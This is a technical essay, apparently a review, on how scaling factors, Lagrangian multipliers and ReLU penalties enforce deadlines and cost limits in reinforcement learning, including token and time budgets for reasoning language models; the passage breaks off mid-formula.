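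A warehouse scheduler from 2020 counts unfinished work at the end of the run. Cals, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Solving the Order Batching and Sequencing Problem using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent to decide whether to collect each online order separately or in a batch with others. The agent loses 0.0075 for each late order, and at the end of the run it receives

(1 − (late orders + unprocessed orders)/all orders)².

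Suppose a run with 400 orders stops early, with 40 orders late and 300 unprocessed. If the formula counted only late orders, the final reward would be 0.81. Counting the unprocessed orders as well reduces it to about 0.02.

Because of the square, each missed order lowers the final reward by less than the one before. Out of 400 orders, the first miss lowers it by about 0.005, but the 301st lowers it by only 0.0012. An agent that has already missed most of its orders therefore has less to gain from meeting another deadline. The separate 0.0075 penalty partly compensates for this, but the simulator checks for lateness when an order is ready to ship, so an order that the agent never collects may not incur the penalty.

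The hourly version of the ReLU penalty also covers unfinished work, because it applies until the job is complete or the run ends. In the earlier example, if the run continues for eight hours after the deadline and κ = 2, abandoning the job reduces the total reward by 16. Finishing it gives a net reduction of only 1, so the agent finishes. But if the run ends an hour after the deadline, abandoning the job reduces the reward by only 2. An agent trained on fixed-length runs may therefore learn to neglect jobs that are due near the end. The designer can reduce this effect by adding a final penalty for unfinished work, or by continuing the run until the queue is empty. In the second case, the run still needs a maximum length, because an untrained agent might never empty the queue.

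Penalising the charge still missing when a car leaves, as in the earlier charging models, avoids part of this problem. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (2026) uses a ReLU of this shortfall as a cost. Because this cost is zero at every other time, the researchers add a small penalty during training for the shortfall shortly before departure. Their reported results count only the shortfall at departure, so an agent that learned to reduce the early penalty without charging the car in time would still do badly in the evaluation.

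### When the best policy is to do less

A penalty can also be so large that the agent avoids work it should attempt. Suppose an agent can accept or decline jobs, and each accepted job earns 1, but one in ten will be two hours late whatever the agent does. The expected reward from accepting a job is 1 − 0.2κ, which is negative for any κ above 5. The agent then declines every job, so it is never late but completes no work.

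If lateness is unacceptable, this is the correct decision. Otherwise, the designer can lower κ or penalize the agent for declining. With a penalty of 1 for each declined job, the agent accepts work as long as κ is below 10. If the penalty for declining is too large, the agent will accept jobs that it cannot finish on time.

Cals and colleagues warn of a similar effect from their penalty for infeasible actions, such as trying to collect an order when no worker is free. Each attempt incurs a penalty of 0.005, and the agent must then choose again. They state that a much larger penalty would lead the agent to complete the run with as few actions as possible, since every action risks another penalty. Avoiding infeasible actions would then influence learning more than avoiding late orders.

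If the penalty for infeasible attempts is too large, the agent might learn to batch orders even when that makes many of them late. As a rough example, suppose the agent makes one infeasible attempt for every 20 successful actions during training, with a penalty of 0.005 per attempt. Collecting 400 orders one at a time takes 400 successful actions, so the penalties total 0.10. Collecting them in batches of ten takes 40, so the penalties total 0.01. If the penalty were ten times larger, the totals would be 1.00 and 0.10, and the difference of 0.90 is almost as large as the highest possible final reward.

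A perfect agent would never attempt an infeasible action, so this penalty wouldn't affect its choices. The distortion comes from mistakes the agent makes while learning. Designers can avoid it by removing infeasible actions from the agent's options, as Zhou does. This works when the program can check an action in advance. Checking whether a worker is absent is easy, but checking whether an action will miss a deadline is much harder when that depends on future events.

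Ending a run early can save the agent money too. In *Electric Bus Charging Schedules Relying on Real Data-Driven Targets* (2025), the agent pays for electricity at each step and incurs a fixed penalty if the bus runs out of charge before its working day is over. Running out of charge ends the run, so the agent pays for no more electricity. The agent risks a flat battery if the penalty is too small, and spends more on charging than necessary if it is too large.

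The researchers found that the best penalty was typically five to ten times the cost of charging for one step. That range may not suit other routes or timetables. If a bus needed 20 more steps of charging to complete its day and the penalty were worth only ten, the agent would lose less reward by letting the battery run flat, ignoring discounting. The designer could instead add the cost of the remaining charging to the penalty, so that the agent can't avoid that cost by stopping early. The rest of the penalty would still determine how cautiously the agent charges the bus.

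## Why is the scaling factor hard to set, and do self-adjusting factors help?

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the agent finds the best policy for its reward. In practice, a learning algorithm estimates the effect of each policy change from a limited number of runs, and a scaling factor κ that is large enough in theory can make those estimates much less reliable. Some methods therefore adjust κ during training. This saves the designer from having to search for a value, but these methods control only an average.

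### What a large factor does to training

A ReLU penalty has no effect on learning until a cost exceeds its limit. Zhang and colleagues used P3O to train a simulated robot to reach a target while limiting its contact with hazard zones and pillars. The untrained robot moved almost at random and rarely reached a pillar, so the pillar penalty had no effect on its learning. As the robot learned to move faster, the pillar limit became harder to meet, but P3O still brought both costs within their limits by the end of training. A scheduling agent could similarly learn to accept more work while every job is on time, and incur the penalty only once the queue is too long.

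When lateness is rare, κ has to be large to compensate, and rare, large penalties are hard to learn from. In the ten-hour plan, one job in ten finishes five hours late. At κ = 33.3, the smallest factor that prevents this, a late job loses 167 and the average penalty is 16.7 per job. If only one job in a thousand is that late, κ has to be 3,333 and a late job loses 16,667. The average penalty is still 16.7, but its standard deviation rises from 50 to 527. Estimating the average with a standard error of 1 takes about 2,500 runs in the first case and about 280,000 in the second. In the second case, a batch of 1,000 jobs has a 37 per cent chance of containing no late jobs, which makes the ten-hour plan look free of risk. In the next batch, a single late job may cancel about a third of what the others earned.

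Programmers often keep such outliers out of training by clipping rewards to a fixed range. Suppose the training code caps the lateness penalty at 10. The penalty reaches that cap when the job is five hours late at κ = 2, and three minutes late at κ = 200. In the ten-hour job without random delays, working all 30 hours gains 20.7, which is more than the maximum penalty, so the agent is late whatever κ is.

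Rescaling changes the effect of κ less visibly. P3O works with *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average from the same state. Zhang and colleagues rescale them to have a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. Suppose the standard deviation before rescaling is 5 for reward advantages and half an hour for tardiness advantages. A κ of 20 then amounts to 20 × 5/0.5 = 200 units of reward per hour. If the standard deviation for tardiness later falls to a tenth of an hour, the same κ amounts to 1,000. Rescaling let the researchers use κ = 20 on quite different tasks, but a designer can no longer read κ as the penalty for an hour of tardiness.

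A large κ also magnifies an error in P3O's own estimates. The algorithm judges each new policy from runs collected with the old one, although the new policy would lead to different states. Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the objective is at most

(1 + κm)·γε√(2δ)/(1 − γ).

Here m is the number of constraints, δ measures how far the new policy is from the old one, and ε is the largest average advantage of the new policy's actions in any state. With one constraint, raising κ from 20 to 200 makes this bound almost ten times as large. To offset that, δ would have to be about 92 times smaller, so the policy could change only in tiny steps. The bound is very pessimistic, at about 294 times ε with the paper's settings, but it indicates that raising κ has a drawback.

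The designer therefore needs to set κ above, but not too far above, a multiplier that nobody knows in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest either raising κ in steps during each update or rescaling the advantages and keeping κ fixed. They report stable training over a wide range of values.

### Finding κ by trial and error

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a bad penalty coefficient makes the algorithm solve a different problem, whereas a bad learning rate only makes it solve the right problem badly. The coefficient sets how much performance is worth giving up to reduce the constrained quantity, and the designer finds out what level of that quantity results only after training. A coefficient that works for one task may fail on another, and a designer with several limits has to choose all the coefficients together.

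To illustrate the difficulty, they trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits with at most 50 per cent of its weights active. They multiplied the active fraction by a coefficient, added the result to the training loss, and searched for a suitable coefficient by repeatedly narrowing the range.

| Training run | Coefficient | Active weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
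| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The researchers accepted any result within one percentage point of the target, so the seventh run counts as a success despite being slightly over the limit. Accuracy on the training data stayed between 99.96 and 100 per cent throughout, so the experiment shows how much computation the search takes but doesn't show any harm from a poor coefficient. A run of this kind takes about eight minutes, but the P3O experiments with one agent needed 10 million simulation steps per run, and seven of those would take a lot of computation.

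In another test, a model had to give one of two classes an average predicted probability of at least 70 per cent. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 coefficients between 0 and 100, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The average was 54 per cent at a coefficient of 1 and 75 per cent at 2.15. They also tried the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a method that adjusts its own coefficient. That method reached the target with 15 of them and settled on a coefficient of 1.83. They acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well have found a suitable value.

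Both experiments used a fixed weighted sum, and only part of the criticism applies to a ReLU penalty. If completion times are predictable and the conditions for exactness hold, every κ above some threshold gives the same result, so the designer doesn't need to find one exact value. With random completion times, κ again sets a trade-off, as in the example with one delayed job in ten.

Their argument about accountability applies to both kinds of penalty. Moving a deadline from 5 pm to 6 pm visibly changes a promise, whereas lowering κ from 34 to 25 can look like routine tuning, even though it makes one job in ten late in that example. A ReLU penalty is somewhat better here than a weighted sum because its formula still contains the deadline D, so anyone can count the jobs that miss it. But the formula doesn't specify how many late jobs are acceptable, so an auditor can't use it to judge whether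 the count is too high.

Ramirez and colleagues agree that a penalty suits a preference with no natural threshold. They argue that a trade-off can be acceptable without meeting a requirement, in reply to the objection that fixed penalties are simple and often good enough. Adjusting the coefficient automatically added only 5.2 per cent to the training time in one of their tests and 1.6 per cent in another. They accept that a model can satisfy a limit in training and break it in use, but a fixed penalty has the same weakness.

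The most serious objection for reinforcement learning is that constrained problems can be hard to solve. The algorithm has to estimate violations from noisy samples, it may oscillate or diverge, and the remedies add their own settings. Ramirez and colleagues reply that the penalised problem is just as noisy, and that a penalty only moves the difficulty into the choice of coefficient. They are right about the noise, but a factor that swings up and down during training adds a problem that a fixed κ doesn't have.

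### Letting the algorithm set the factor

In the *Lagrangian method*, the designer chooses a limit and the algorithm looks for the factor. After each round of training, it measures the constrained quantity and updates

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(measured value − limit)),

where η is the step size. The factor λ rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls when there is room to spare. If the designer allows an average tardiness of 12 minutes in the example with one delayed job in ten, λ should settle at about 25. The designer states the 12 minutes and never has to find the 25.

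For a hard deadline, the natural limit on average tardiness is zero. Tardiness is never negative, so it can never be below this limit, and λ never falls. In the same example, λ rises until it reaches at least 33.3 and the agent stops being late. If delays have no upper bound, some jobs are always late, so λ keeps growing and the agent does less and less work. Ramirez and colleagues regard a multiplier that never stops growing as a useful warning that the constraint may be impossible to satisfy. Convergence proofs for these methods commonly assume that some policy stays strictly below the limit, which is impossible when the limit is zero tardiness.

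The choice of η also matters. Suppose that in the original ten-hour job the designer limits completion time itself to ten hours, and the agent finds its best plan immediately after every update. The agent now loses λ for each hour after the deadline and gains λ for each hour before it. Starting from λ = 0, it plans the following hours:

| Round | η = 0.05 | η = 0.2 | η = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
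| 2 | 19.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.6 | 8.9 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 11.0 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Eventually | 10 | 10 | Alternates between 5.4 and 14.6 |

With the smallest step, the agent is late in every round as it approaches the ten-hour limit. With the largest step, λ overshoots every time, and in the long run every second job is 4.6 hours late. The average completion time is still exactly ten hours, so the agent satisfies the limit on average.

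A real agent also takes time to respond to a new λ, during which λ keeps changing. Belouadah and colleagues call the result *dual lag*, in which the agent breaks the limit before λ has risen enough and becomes too cautious once λ has risen too far.

Control engineers, who deal with similar overshoot in heating systems and motors, would call the ordinary update *integral control*, because λ is a running total of past violations. A *PID controller* adds a proportional term, which depends on the present violation, and a derivative term, which depends on how fast the violation is changing. When a violation shrinks, these terms lower the penalty before the running total falls. In the earlier sine-and-cosine example, the ordinary update never settled on the best permitted point, but Ramirez and colleagues reached it at every limit they tested by adding a strong enough proportional term.

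The benefit in reinforcement learning is less consistent. Milosevic and colleagues tested a Lagrangian version of PPO with and without PID control on eight simulated robot tasks, each with a cost limit of 25. Neither method was their own, so the comparison is less open to bias than most. The mean cost exceeded the limit in four tasks without PID and in three with it. On a task where a car has to find buttons, PID reduced the mean cost across five training runs from 39.2 ± 41.1 to 23.8 ± 6.0, so it made training much more predictable. But on a task with a racing car, PID reduced the reward from 30.9 to 8.1, and the mean cost was 33.3, slightly higher than without PID.

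### When no fixed weights give the right policy

Even a perfectly tuned multiplier may not identify the policy the designer wants. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of an agent that monitors two regions, R₁ and R₂. From a third place, R₀, it must go to R₁ or R₂, and from either region it can stay or return to R₀. The agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at R₀. One solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability, which gives each place a third of the time.

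Suppose the designer instead awards 1 point for each step at R₀, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both below 1, the agent returns to R₀ whenever it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for R₁ and R₂. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the agent stays in R₁ permanently. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same, including one that never visits R₂. No fixed choice of λ₁ and λ₂ makes the agent prefer the right policy.

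A ReLU penalty on the long-run shares of time would solve this problem. If the score is the share of time at R₀ minus κ times any shortfall in R₁ and R₂, the right policies score highest for any κ above 1. But that score depends on how the agent has divided its time over the whole run, so the program cannot calculate it step by step from the agent's current location.

The ordinary multiplier update doesn't settle on a good policy here either. As λ₁ and λ₂ rise and fall around 1, the agent switches between staying in a region and leaving it at once. Over a long period the agent divides its time correctly, but no single policy does, so a designer who stops training and deploys the latest policy gets an agent that neglects part of its job. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also measured how far the agent's behaviour lags behind the multipliers. In one run, λ₁ passed 1 after about 382,000 rounds,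 but the agent changed its behaviour only after about 390,000, because it had to relearn what to do.

The remedy is to include the multipliers in the agent's state. During training, the program draws multipliers at random, and the agent learns the best behaviour for each combination. After training, the multipliers keep updating as the agent acts. Each region's multiplier records how far the agent has fallen behind there, and the agent can switch as soon as the multiplier crosses the critical value. In a larger test with four regions, the agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in them. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

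They prove that, under their assumptions, the long-run averages satisfy the limits with probability 1 and the reward comes within a margin of the optimum that shrinks as the step size does. A scheduler built this way could keep average tardiness over thousands of jobs below 12 minutes, because each very late job would make it put more weight on avoiding lateness. But this adjustment would happen only after jobs had been late, and the proof doesn't guarantee anything about any particular job.

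### P3O's results

Zhang and colleagues compared P3O with three other algorithms. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) solves a simplified version of the constrained problem at each update. PPO-Lagrangian uses the multiplier update described above. FOCOPS calculates an ideal next policy, then moves the neural network towards it.

In AntCircle, a four-legged robot earns reward for running round a wide circle, and each step outside a safe area counts as 1 towards a limit of 50 per run. PointGather is the earlier task with apples and bombs, where each bomb counts as 1. The ± figures are 95 per cent confidence intervals for the mean, from five training runs per algorithm.

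| Algorithm | AntCircle reward | AntCircle cost (limit 50) | PointGather reward | PointGather cost (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.92 ± 11.67 | 46.18 ± 7.49 | 4.57 ± 0.54 | 0.51 ± 0.10 |
| CPO | 214.45 ± 26.32 | 57.66 ± 9.42 | 3.11 ± 0.29 | 0.73 ± 0.17 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 189.82 ± 52.12 | 27.71 ± 7.33 | 3.49 ± 0.33 | 0.48 ± 0.09 |
| FOCOPS | 232.08 ± 19.87 | 34.50 ± 11.21 | 3.14 ± 0.79 | 0.51 ± 0.14 |

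P3O earned the most reward in both tasks, by 9 to 34 per cent in AntCircle and 31 to 47 per cent in PointGather. In AntCircle, it also used most of its cost allowance, while PPO-Lagrangian used little more than half. Using the whole allowance is a strength when the limit applies to average cost, but a problem when the limit is hard, because a policy whose average cost is at the limit will usually exceed it in many individual runs.

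The confidence intervals measure uncertainty in the mean, not variation between single runs. In AntCircle, the interval for P3O extends to 53.67, so the true mean may be above 50. In PointGather, the measured mean of 0.51 is slightly over the limit. With eight bombs on the map, that mean could come from hitting one bomb in 51 per cent of runs or all eight in about 6 per cent. If each bomb hit were a missed deadline, a hard real-time system would fail in either case. Testing more runs would narrow the interval but would not prevent misses.

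PointGather's reward also includes an ordinary penalty. The agent gains 1 for each apple and loses 1 for each bomb, even when the algorithm ignores the constraint. Since the number of bombs is never negative, the bomb deduction amounts to a per-run ReLU penalty with a limit of zero and κ = 1. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent on this reward alone. It avoided bombs to some extent but did not meet the constraint's limit of 0.5.

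### Newer penalties

Later researchers have tried to influence the agent before it reaches the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the ReLU in P3O with a smooth function called CELU. If x is the estimated excess of the average cost over its limit, negative when there is room to spare, the penalty is κ times

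x if x ≥ 0, and a·(e^(x/a) − 1) if x < 0.

Outside the limit, this is the same as the ReLU penalty. Inside, it becomes a bonus for spare room that levels off at κa. If the bonus kept growing, it could make the agent too cautious to do its task. Hazra and colleagues give the example of a robot that takes such a wide detour around a pond that it never reaches its goal.

The bonus gives the agent feedback before its first violation, but it also moves the best policy away from the limit. Hazra and colleagues state a theorem that the solution stays the same if κ is at least the Lagrange multiplier. The ten-hour job is a counterexample. Its multiplier is 1.82, but with κ = 20, the value used in the paper, the best plan is 8.86 hours when a = 0.5 and 9.76 hours when a = 0.1, because close to the deadline the bonus for stopping earlier is worth more than the work given up. Raising κ to 200 with a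 = 0.5 shortens the plan to 7.76 hours, whereas a ReLU penalty would leave it at ten. The paper's other theorem allows for an error that grows with κ and a.

Some designers would welcome such a safety margin, but its size depends on how much the agent gains from extra time, which they may not know. The method also has two numbers to tune. Hazra and colleagues set a to 0.5, 0.1 and 1.0 in three groups of benchmark tasks, all with a limit of 25. Their algorithm had the fewest violations overall in two of the groups. In the group with a = 0.1, it earned more reward but often broke the limit.

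*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (C3PO) keeps the ReLU but moves the point where it starts. Each update can use only a fraction w of the remaining room below the limit without a penalty. With w = 0.05, a limit of 25 and a current cost of 5, the penalty begins once an update raises the estimated cost by more than 1. The permitted increase shrinks as the policy approaches the limit, and after 45 updates that each use their full share, a tenth of the original room remains. If the policy is already over the limit, the penalty is the same as in P3O. Milosevic and colleagues, who developed C3PO, argue that a policy that reaches the limit too early in training can get stuck there with a poor reward.

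C3PO was tested with κ = 30 on the same eight tasks as the two Lagrangian methods. In six of them, its mean cost was between 1.2 and 20.2, below the limit of 25. Staying so far below the limit sometimes reduced its reward. On the simulated humanoid task, C3PO used almost none of the allowed cost and scored 5,389, compared with 5,814 for PPO-Lagrangian. In the other two tasks, C3PO earned more reward than either Lagrangian method but clearly exceeded the limit, with mean costs of 53.4 ± 22.3 and 37.9 ± 1.7. Starting the penalty early therefore did not ensure that the final policy kept even its average cost within the limit.

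CSPO, from Belouadah and colleagues, adds a squared ReLU to a multiplier. The strength of this correction depends on how sensitive the cost is to changes in the policy. The shortest step back to the limit has a length of about g/G, where g is the excess cost and G is the rate at which the cost changes as the policy's parameters move in the steepest direction. Suppose average tardiness is two hours over its limit. If moving the parameters by one unit changes tardiness by four hours, a step of half a unit is enough. If it changes tardiness by only half an hour, the step has to be four units. A correction of fixed strength could overshoot in the first case and be too weak in the second.

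The algorithm aims to remove only a chosen fraction of the excess at each update because its estimates of g and G are noisy. In Belouadah and colleagues' own tests, CSPO returned to the limit faster than other penalty and Lagrangian methods and earned more reward while respecting it. Their theoretical guarantee is weaker, covering only convergence to an approximate solution of the constrained problem, and halving the permitted error multiplies the bound on the number of updates by 64.

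## What happens when language models are trained under length and time limits?

A language model writes one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A *reasoning model* writes out its working, often for thousands of tokens, before answering. Long working costs money and keeps users waiting, so developers often set a token budget and reduce the reward for outputs that exceed it. The budget acts as a deadline. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the output's length L and budget B replace T and D.

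Extra length also brings diminishing returns, as extra hours did in the ten-hour job. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) found in *L1* that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of length, so each doubling of the tokens improved accuracy by about the same amount. An answer that has reached its budget can therefore still improve with more working.

This likeness no longer holds when the real limit is in seconds. A program can count tokens exactly and stop the model at any token, but the time those tokens take depends on the model, the hardware and any outside tools. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) define running time as generation time plus time spent waiting for tools. They had models of several sizes play text adventure games under time limits. When tools responded instantly and the limit was 50 to 120 seconds, a model with 8 billion parameters beat a larger one with 32 billion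 on the game *Detective* because it could make more moves. When each tool call took about 50 seconds, the larger model did best on all four games.

### A penalty that starts before the cut-off

Training programs also cut off, or *truncate*, any output that reaches a maximum length. If a ReLU penalty starts at that same length, it is always zero because no output can exceed it. A truncated output then loses reward only because its answer is missing.

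Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, noticed that punishing truncated outputs made training noisy, because a sound line of reasoning could lose reward merely for being long. Ignoring those outputs during training raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30 to 36 per cent. The researchers later added a "soft overlong punishment", which starts 4,096 tokens before the cut-off. For an output of L tokens, it adds to the reward:

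- 0, if L is at most 16,384;
- (16,384 − L)/4,096, if L is between 16,384 and 20,480;
- −1, if L is above 20,480.

This is a ReLU penalty with a deadline of 16,384 tokens, a κ of 1/4,096 per token and a cap of 1, which it reaches at the end of a 4,096-token buffer. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a correct answer that uses the whole buffer still nets 0, more than a wrong answer that finishes on time. Within the buffer, the model increases its expected reward by continuing whenever another 100 tokens would raise its chance of being right by more than about 1.2 percentage points.

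Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 38 to 41 per cent when the researchers added the penalty, a gain of about one question out of 30. They had already made two other changes, so the gain shows what the penalty added to those, not what it would do alone. The comparison covers only accuracy, so it does not show whether fewer answers ran into the buffer.

### Asking for a particular length

Aggarwal and Welleck put the limit in the prompt, so users can choose a different one for each question. Their first reward gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts α = 0.0003 for every token above or below the requested length. A correct answer that is 1,000 tokens too long or too short therefore gets 0.7. They call the resulting model L1-Exact.

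They then trained it further to treat the requested length as a maximum. A wrong answer now earns 0, and a correct one earns

α·(B − L) + 0.5, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

If α is still 0.0003, a correct answer earns 0.5 exactly on budget, 0.65 if it is 500 tokens shorter, and 0.35 if it is 500 tokens longer. Unlike a ReLU penalty, this reward has no kink at the budget, because each token saved adds the same amount just below the budget as just above it. A wrong answer earns nothing at any length, so the model has no incentive to finish on time when an attempt is going to fail.

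On mathematics questions, L1-Exact's average length was within about 3 per cent of the request, but long answers can offset short ones in that average. The root mean square error, which measures the typical size of a single miss, was 18 per cent, or about 370 tokens on a request for 2,048. If the misses fall evenly on both sides, half the answers are too long. Another 500 training steps reduced the error to 10 per cent but slightly lowered accuracy at longer lengths. Outside mathematics, the original L1-Exact's average length was off by 21 per cent on reasoning tests and 41 per cent on general knowledge.

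Short limits also reduce accuracy. On AIME 2025, L1-Exact answered 22.5 per cent of questions correctly, but only 12.3 per cent when the prompt specified 1,024 tokens. The model it was trained from scored 27.3 per cent.

Other developers have adopted or changed these rewards. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training with both, for budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. *BudgetThinker* (2025) penalises an overrun more heavily than a shortfall of the same size, so its reward again has a kink at the budget.

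### Correct but late, or wrong but on time

Most of these systems learn with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) or a variant of it. For each question, the model writes a group of answers. The program scores each answer by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like those with positive scores and less likely to write ones like those with negative scores.

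This normalisation can cancel κ altogether. If all four answers in a group are correct and one is late, the late answer gets −1.5 and the others get 0.5, whatever κ is and whether the answer is one token late or a thousand. κ does matter in a group with both right and wrong answers, because it determines how large the penalty is compared with the reward for being right.

Adding separate rewards together can also give different failures the same score. If an answer earns 1 for being correct and 1 for being on time, a correct but late answer and a wrong but punctual one both total 1, and normalising the total cannot separate them.

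*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore normalises each reward within the group, then adds the results. The table compares the two methods on an invented group of four answers to a hard question. It leaves out GDPO's final rescaling across all questions, which doesn't change the order of the answers.

| Answer | Total reward | Normalised total | Normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
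| Correct, late | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Wrong, on time | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Wrong, on time | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Wrong, late | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

Separate normalisation scores the correct answer higher here because only one answer in four is correct, while two are on time. It gives more weight to whichever result is rarer in the group, which isn't always correctness. If one answer is correct and on time, one is correct but late, and two are wrong but on time, the correct late answer gets −0.63 and the wrong ones get −0.37. The method therefore penalises late answers more heavily once most answers are on time.

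In some groups GDPO makes no difference. If two answers are correct but late and a third is wrong but on time, the two normalised rewards cancel exactly. The paper uses this case as an example of a distinction that GDPO preserves, but the distinction is lost once the rewards are added.

The researchers trained three models with a limit of 4,000 tokens and tested them with a limit of 32,000. The table gives the AIME results for two of the models. The last two rows come from a version in which only correct answers could receive the length reward.

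| Model and training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, before training | 29.8% | 91.5% |
| GRPO | 23.1% | 10.8% |
| GDPO | 29.4% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Both methods made late answers much rarer, and GDPO did better on both measures. Restricting the length reward to correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 4.6 points under GDPO but made late answers about 60 times as common. Short wrong answers no longer earned a length reward, which weakened the incentive to stop early on hard questions.

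Changing the weight of the length reward had much less effect. Cutting it to three quarters or a half hardly changed the share of late AIME answers. The researchers attribute this to brevity being much easier to learn than correctness. When the smaller model was trained, its length reward was near the maximum within about 100 steps, while its accuracy fell at first.

That training run also shows that the worst cases can get worse while the average stays good. Under GRPO, the average length reward stayed close to perfect throughout, but the longest answer in each batch began to grow sharply after about 400 steps, while under GDPO the longest answer kept shrinking.

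### Adjusting the length penalty during training

The weight on length can also adjust itself, as in the Lagrangian methods described earlier. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, subtract

λ·max(0, L − B)/B

from the reward of each answer and update λ from the average length of each batch. The penalty applies only to late answers, but λ depends on all of them, so it can settle, or even fall to zero, while many answers are still late. The researchers chose an average limit deliberately, because hard problems need more tokens than easy ones.

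They also cap λ at B/(Lmax − B), where Lmax is the longest output allowed in training. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the cap is 1. At that cap, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer on time, and any shorter correct answer earns more. The cap stops the model from learning to prefer a quick wrong answer to a slow correct one, but a designer who wants a hard deadline would need the model to have that preference.

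The table shows the results for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small mathematics model. The average covers AIME 2024 and three other mathematics tests.

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME mean length | Average accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before LACONIC | 38.75% | 8,140 | 51.06% | 5,176 |
| LACONIC, B = 2,000 | 34.79% | 3,976 | 50.28% | 2,462 |
| LACONIC, B = 1,000 | 28.12% | 2,665 | 47.05% | 1,643 |

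With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the model halved its average answer length and lost less than one point of accuracy. But its mean length on AIME was almost twice the budget, so many answers must have exceeded it. The average over all four tests was also above the budget. In training, the average length had stayed near the budget, but the tests had a different mix of questions and allowed 32,000 tokens instead of 4,000.

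The paper's theoretical guarantee concerns accuracy. Under idealised assumptions, using a ReLU lowers reward by at most B/Lmax compared with the best policy that meets the average limit. That bound is 50 percentage points at these settings, so the experiments are a much better guide to the likely loss than the theorem.

The researchers also tested λ·(L − B)/B without the ReLU. This version rewards every token saved, even when the answer is already within budget. Early in training, the model's outputs became extremely short and useless. It later recovered, but its final results with a budget of 1,500 tokens were an average accuracy of 47.37 per cent and a length of 3,281 tokens, compared with 48.33 per cent and 2,119 tokens with the ReLU.

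Later work has used the adaptive weight as a baseline. In *When Rewards Disagree* (2026), a study of models that reason about video, the researchers tuned the baseline's target length by hand to 2,500 tokens so that its outputs would match those of their own method. Although the algorithm chose the weight, they still needed several attempts to get the length they wanted. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that Su and Cardie instead adjust the length penalty based on the model's current accuracy.

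### Agents that share one budget over many steps

An agent that works through a task by writing code or calling other software must divide its budget among many turns. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, compared ways of training such agents. They limited tokens, software calls or turns, and told the agent at each turn how much of its budget remained. Most of the tests used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps.

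The table shows each method's *regret*, the average gap in percentage points between its rate of success within budget and the best method's rate at the same budget. A correct result within budget normally earns 1, and a wrong one earns 0.

| Treatment of a run that exceeds its budget | Regret |
|---|---|
| Linear penalty on the excess, as in DAPO | 14.01 |
| Stop the run at the budget during training | 7.56 |
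| Reward of −1, even if the result is correct | 6.00 |
| Reward of 0, even if the result is correct | 3.33 |
| Learned flat penalty plus a linear penalty, each at most 0.5 | 2.92 |

The linear penalty, the closest of these to a ReLU penalty, did worst by a wide margin. As in the ten-hour job, it subtracts very little for a small overrun. That can't be the whole explanation, because a reward that decayed exponentially past the budget also penalized small overruns lightly, and its regret was only 4.32. The researchers used a single random seed in each setting, so chance could have decided the order of the top two methods, which had similar results.

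The reward of −1 generally kept the largest share of runs within budget, because it scores a failed run that finishes on time above a successful one that finishes late. Lamb and colleagues suggest that this reward also made the agent hesitant near the limit, which would explain why the agent completed fewer tasks. No method kept every run within budget in every setting.

The two flat rewards also produced fairly small overruns, although neither gives a late agent an incentive to finish sooner. An agent that has learned to plan for the limit may usually be close to finishing when it exceeds the limit.

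The method with the lowest regret learns a separate flat penalty for each budget size. With a single penalty for all budget sizes, an agent could exceed the tight budgets and compensate by staying under the generous ones.

### Training against the clock

Ma and colleagues trained a model with a limit in seconds, using a timer that the model could consult. An answer after the limit earns nothing. A wrong answer on time earns a small fixed reward, and a correct one earns more, plus a bonus proportional to

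sin(π/2 × time used/time allowed).

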